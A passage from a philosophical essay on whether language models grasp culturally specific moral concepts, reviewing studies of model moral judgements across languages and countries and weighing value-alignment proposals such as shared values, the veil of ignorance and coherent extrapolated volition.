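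However, the models were not reciting stock phrases. Farid and colleagues traced more than 26,000 responses back to the training text and found that only about 3 per cent of the wording matched it exactly. If a model has phrase-book competence, it is an unusual kind, because the model composes nearly all the phrases itself.

*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) looked for signs that language models reflect what people learn from living in a place about how far they can trust its courts and officials. It covered nine language communities that differ widely in corruption, the rule of law and press freedom. The models' moral ratings varied across languages no more for stories about institutions than for other stories. This fits the view that a community's text conveys less than living there does, but it would be stronger evidence if people from the nine communities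 had disagreed about the same stories.

### Speaking for a country

Other researchers tell a model which country to speak for and compare its answers with surveys. In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) had six downloadable models answer a moral questionnaire as people from each of 19 countries, 50 times per country. The questionnaire has 36 statements, such as "I believe chastity is an important virtue". Münker concluded that the models flatten the moral differences between cultures. For example, people's answers about loyalty, authority and purity vary a lot from country to country, but one Llama model's answers varied much less.

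This conclusion is truer of some models than others. The smaller Mistral model gave reliably different answers for different countries on only 2 of the 36 statements, but the larger one did so on 32 and the smaller Qwen model on 34. Different answers are not necessarily correct, and none of the models matched people closely. Münker also concludes that the models represent Western countries better, yet in the study's figures the average gap between models and people is smaller for the five African countries than for the five European ones. The size of the gaps is hard to interpret because several exceed 4, the largest possible difference between two averages on a scale from 1 to 5.

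Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, show that a model's answers depend greatly on how one asks. They put 101 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of people's beliefs, to four models. They either changed only the language, told the model that the user came from a certain country, asked it to answer as a person from that country, or asked it to predict how such a person would answer. The table shows how far, on average, each method moved the model's answers towards those of the people surveyed, on a scale from 0 to 1. A negative number means the answers moved away.

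| Model | Language only | User's country | Answer as a person from there | Predict a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Even the best of these improvements are modest. Prediction reduced GPT-5.4's distance from the survey from 0.34 to 0.27, about a fifth. A perfect forecaster would still be some distance from the survey, since a single answer cannot match a country whose people disagree. Speaking a country's language had almost no effect by itself, which is further evidence that the models do not have a separate moral outlook for each language.

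Three of the four models were better at predicting what a person would say than at speaking as that person. In this they resemble Williams's observer, who can say what a people would call F but can't call anything F herself. The models improved most on religion, gender roles, and work, and least on trust in institutions and on democracy. An outsider who had only read about Egypt might make similar mistakes.

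In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) studied the advice models give, since users seldom ask them to fill in a survey. Three models answered ten personal dilemmas, on subjects such as arranged marriage, an eldest child who wants to move abroad, and a relative who has broken the law, from users presented as coming from ten countries. Two other models rated each of the 840 answers from 1, for advice that puts the family or group first, to 5, for advice that puts the individual first. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers from the user's country. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85. For Japan, the advice was 0.43 points less individualist than the survey answers, perhaps because the models relied on an old stereotype.

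These gaps are only suggestive. Jeripity Venkata compared the advice on arranged marriage with what people in each country think about divorce, and someone can accept divorce while still wanting her parents to find her a husband. The result for Japan might reflect the choice of survey questions as much as any stereotype. All these studies also concern models released by the first half of 2026, and newer models may do better.

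### Whether models can go on and go further

To pass MacIntyre's test, a model would have to use a community's moral words in new ways that competent speakers accept. Agreement with the World Values Survey would not show that it can do this, because the survey's results are public and its training data may include them.

*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of research that applies psychological tests to language models, concludes that the models mostly imitate moral talk without understanding the concepts. It cites Simmons's finding that models tailor their moral justifications to the political identity mentioned in the prompt. This is good evidence that a model does not hold the views it expresses, but weaker evidence that it fails to understand them. A speechwriter who can argue convincingly for either party evidently knows what each party would count as a reason.

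*Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) comes closer to MacIntyre's test. It has models write the morals of stories in several languages to assess how well the models fit different cultures. One moral it lists, "Even in adversity, one can find strength and create something new", would suit a great many stories from anywhere. Writing a moral for an unfamiliar story requires some judgement, but the model doesn't have to decide whether a particular concept, such as *lek*, applies.

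Nobody seems to have run that more direct test on a model, though the comparison of native speakers and immigrants in Bali could easily include one. If the Balinese judges could not pick out the model's answers, then a learner could use *lek* competently without ever having been a child, felt embarrassed or feared death. The claim that every learner needs such experiences would then be false, at least for competent use.

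Even this would not show that moral languages can do without them, because the text a model learns from comes from people who had childhoods and felt embarrassed. A model's use of *lek* might depend on theirs, like the stranger's use of "Londonderry", even if the model always used the word correctly.

### Learning altruism from a cooking game

Children learn much about generosity by watching others share. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tried to have an AI system learn in a similar way, using inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers decide what earns a reward, and the system finds behaviour that earns a lot of it. The inverse method starts with people's behaviour and estimates which rewards would explain it.

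The team recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who described themselves as White and 110 as Latino, to play a video game. Two cooks in adjoining kitchens had a minute to make as much onion soup as possible. The player's onions were close to the stove, while the other cook, secretly a computer program, had to walk much further for hers. The player could leave an onion for her on a bridge between the kitchens, but this took time away from making his own soup. In the first round, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White players shared 0.14.

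Oliveira and colleagues then estimated the rewards for each group separately. They measured altruism by dividing the average reward at each step of sharing an onion by the average reward at each step of cooking it:

sharing ratio = average reward for sharing ÷ average reward for cooking.

The system that had learned from Latino players had the higher ratio, and it still did when the researchers rearranged the kitchens in six ways. They also gave both systems a new problem, in which each repeatedly chose whether to keep its money or donate one unit to a poorer agent. The system that had learned from Latino players donated more often.

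A system that only copied the players' movements could not have done this, since nobody in the kitchen game donates money. But the researchers made the connection themselves by treating onions and money as two examples of a resource. They had also chosen which features of the kitchen could carry a reward, such as whether the other cook had an onion. The system therefore learned how much each group valued helping, using an idea of helping that the researchers had supplied. A student of *li*, by contrast, has to find out for herself whether it is the bow, the place or the host's rank that matters. Oliveira and colleagues also did not ask any people to play the donation game, so nobody knows whether the two groups would differ there.

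Another weakness in the comparison with a child raised in a culture is that the groups were far from uniform. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), an earlier version of the work, reports that gender, age, race and political views together explained only 8 per cent of the variation in sharing. Sharing also depended on recent experience. After a minute of help from the other cook in the second round, players shared about twice as much in the third as they had in the first. This increase was about as large as the difference between the groups.

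### What behaviour and survey answers leave out

*Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) objects to current AI methods on the grounds that two people can do the same thing for quite different reasons. It uses Geertz's best-known example, the Balinese cockfight. A man bets a large part of his yearly income, at even odds, on the plainly weaker bird. A system that inferred his values from his bets might conclude that he liked losing money or knew nothing about birds. According to Geertz, the man was standing by his allies and protecting his reputation.

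Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty. They note that Maasai men in East Africa play a standard trust game differently when the experimenter presents it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. The choices and payoffs are the same, but the men treat the game as a different occasion. A system given only the moves would have to attribute the difference to a change in how much the men valued money or trust.

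*Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture* (Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh, 2025) argues that surveys have a related problem. A survey may record how many people in a country agree that men make better business executives, but not what agreeing means in the life of someone who works for a woman. Culture also includes much that people do but can't explain, and this never reaches the data. Orlowski and colleagues want models to produce "thick outputs", a term adapted from Geertz's "thick description", an account of what people do that includes what it means to them. They say a model must represent a limited and clearly defined cultural setting, be able to express its nuances, and respond to the setting that the user's message implies.

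They are right that a high survey score proves little. A model could answer 90 per cent of questions about Java correctly and still not understand why the young widower kept smiling. A low score is more informative, because a model that badly misjudged how religious Egyptians are would probably misunderstand an Egyptian who mentioned God. To establish that a model does understand a culture, Orlowski and colleagues recommend ethnographic study and the judgement of users from that culture. This seems sensible, though it is slow, and the users will sometimes disagree.

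People who build such systems have accepted part of the criticism. Oliveira and colleagues call for training on a much wider range of tasks and settings, and for checks on whether the result reflects values that people in the group hold. Schmer-Galunder also asks what entitles machine-learning researchers to decide what other people's values are. Laukkonen and colleagues, who include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, avoid claiming that authority. They propose that users and communities should define a good life for themselves and be able to change a system that has it wrong.

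That would be an improvement, but it relies on people being able to say what they value. A Balinese village asked to write instructions for its AI system might leave out *lek* because it would not occur to anyone that the instructions needed to include it.

### A common core or local values

Even if a system learned every moral language perfectly, its developers would still have to choose which values it should act on. They could choose values that all cultures share. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) suggests starting from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of basic values, such as benevolence, achievement and power, which he developed from surveys in many countries. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) puts universal values at the top and adds layers for nations, industries and single organisations,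 each of which must be consistent with the layers above it.

This proposal assumes that all people hold some values in common, and the search through the moral codes of 256 societies gives that assumption some support. But shared values are usually too general to settle a dispute. Tzeng and Dignum imagine a factory that pollutes a region and also brings it jobs. One person defends the factory because jobs are good for the community, and another opposes it because pollution is bad for the community. Both appeal to the same value, so a system given only that value could not choose between them. If somebody told it how to weigh jobs against pollution, its choice would depend on that person's judgement.

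The developers could instead let each community's system follow that community's values. Oliveira and colleagues propose this for AI in general, and *Positive Alignment* would give communities much the same freedom. This approach assumes less about common humanity than any other proposal, since two communities need not share anything. But it assumes that a community has values of its own for a system to learn, which is often doubtful. For example, a system that had learned the average opinion among the Mohists' neighbours would have told a Mohist to spend more on funerals.

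Jeripity Venkata's study raises the same question because it treats advice to an Indian user as biased if it is more individualist than Indian survey answers. But a woman who asks whether she must accept the husband her parents have chosen may be asking because she does not share the average view. The model would serve her badly if it assumed either that she shared that view or that she wanted to leave home.

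A community's values may also be unjust to some of its members. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, points out that even strong public support would not make a discriminatory policy just. Oliveira and colleagues would add filters to stop a system from learning prejudice or breaking the law. This is reasonable, but somebody has to decide what counts as prejudice, and that decision cannot be based on the community's own values if they include the prejudice.

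### A fair procedure

People who disagree about values may still agree on how to choose among them. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, made an early case for this in "Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment" (2020). He argued that developers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair, rather than try to find the true moral theory and build it into their systems. He considered human rights that many traditions already endorse, voting methods, and John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing what their own place in it will be.

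Laura Weidinger, Gabriel and colleagues tested a version of the veil of ignorance in experiments published in 2023. People chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help the members of a group. Those who did not know their position in the group were more likely to have the assistant help whoever was worst off.

People can take this approach without sharing a moral code, but they must be able to give and follow reasons, and be willing to treat one another as equals while they decide. The second requirement is already a moral commitment, and not everyone accepts it. A Confucian might think it absurd to choose rules for fathers and sons while pretending not to know which of them he was. Neuman cites Iris Marion Young's similar worry that the ideal of impartiality lets a dominant group present its own standpoint as everybody's.

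People who accept the veil of ignorance can still disagree about what to choose behind it. Suppose one set of rules would give two people 10 and 2 units of well-being, and another would give them 5 and 4. The economist John Harsanyi assumed that the chooser has an equal chance of being either person and wants the highest expected well-being. He would therefore choose the first set, which averages 6 units rather than 4.5. Rawls gave priority to the worst off, so he would prefer the second, where the worse-off person has 4 units rather than 2. A developer who builds the veil into an AI system still has to choose between Harsanyi's rule and Rawls's.

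Neuman considers whether a language model could itself be a fair judge. Rawls asked people to forget who they are, which nobody can really do. A model has no class, nationality or family to forget, and it has learned from the arguments of many people who have them. Neuman calls this a "view from everywhere", but warns that the model may only be averaging its texts or repeating whatever its developers rewarded. The study by Farid and colleagues gives this warning some support, since a view from everywhere would presumably not favour consequences in five out of six languages. A model's lack of a stake is also a disadvantage, because although nobody can bribe it with land, it has never depended on land.

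### What people would want on reflection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, has made the most ambitious proposal. In "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004), he suggested that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. The system would act where these improved wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. The idea is attractive because a system built in 1700 to follow the values of the time would have gone on defending slavery, whereas one that followed what people would think on reflection might have helped to end it.

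The proposal works only if people's improved wishes agree on enough to be useful. Yudkowsky tied this hope to what he called the psychological unity of humankind, which he defended in a 2008 essay with an argument from evolutionary psychology. A complex organ such as the eye depends on many genes working together, and sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation. A new gene that helps only alongside twenty others will hardly ever help anyone unless nearly everyone already has those twenty. Complex machinery has to spread through the whole species before evolution can build on it, so individuals differ mostly in simpler ways. The same should be true of brains, including whatever in them produces moral judgement.

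The argument makes it plausible that people share complicated mental machinery, but sharing it does not mean they would reach the same values. Nearly all children are born able to learn a language, yet reflection would not lead Irish speakers and English speakers to settle on the same one. If moral learning works like this, the shared machinery might explain how an outsider can learn *li* without giving her any reason to adopt it. The argument also leaves open which moral preferences, if any, belong to the machinery. The best-known candidate was a preference for helpers, but the largest test found no evidence of it.

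The islanders of Yasawa show why it is hard to say what reflection would produce. They gave intentions more weight after researchers prompted them to think about other people's thoughts, which could be seen as a small step towards agreement. But people in Los Angeles might give intentions less weight if a researcher prompted them to think about the person who got hurt. Somebody has to decide what people should reflect on and in what order, and that choice may affect the wishes they end up with.

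Nobody could check the result, either. Most outsiders would be inclined to believe a system's prediction that the Ilongot would give up headhunting after enough reflection. They should be as suspicious of that prediction as of one that they themselves would take up headhunting after enough reflection.

### One field and two communities

Suppose the Irish and the settlers in the town of 1700 have an AI system that keeps the land register and speaks both languages like a native. The settler who fenced the field asks it to record him as the owner, and his Irish neighbours ask it to record that no one can own the field.

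The system understands the quarrel better than anyone in the town. It can explain to the settler that his neighbours do not mean that the land is still available, and to the neighbours that he honestly believes he took nothing from anybody. It could predict what each side would say about a mill on the river. This might calm the quarrel and perhaps lead to a compromise. If it did not, the system would still have to write something in the register. Leaving the entry blank would not be neutral, because the fence would still be there.

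Shared values do not settle the dispute, because both communities think people should respect what belongs to others. Nor can the system follow each community's own values. It could print both names of the town on a map, but it cannot both let the cattle into the field and keep them out. If it held a vote, the larger community would win this dispute and probably the next one. If it required both communities to consent to any change, it would first have to decide whether the change was putting up the fence or taking it down.

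The veil of ignorance looks more promising. People who did not know whether they would be Irish or English might agree to share the grazing, or to let the settler keep part of the field and pay for it. The Irish could object that this treats the field as something to divide up, which they have said all along it is not. The system could also try to work out what both sides would think after long reflection. The settler might come to see the field as he sees the commons at home, and agree that the fence should go. But if the system took down his fence because of an opinion he did not yet hold, he would reasonably feel that it had taken the Irish side.

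All of these attempts rely on the system's knowledge of both languages, but none shows that this knowledge gives it the right to decide. A court interpreter may understand both parties better than the judge does, but that doesn't entitle her to give the verdict. The two communities could grant the system that right, for instance by agreeing in advance to accept its entries and to a procedure for appealing them. If only the settlers agreed, the Irish would have no more reason to accept its ruling than they had to accept the fence.
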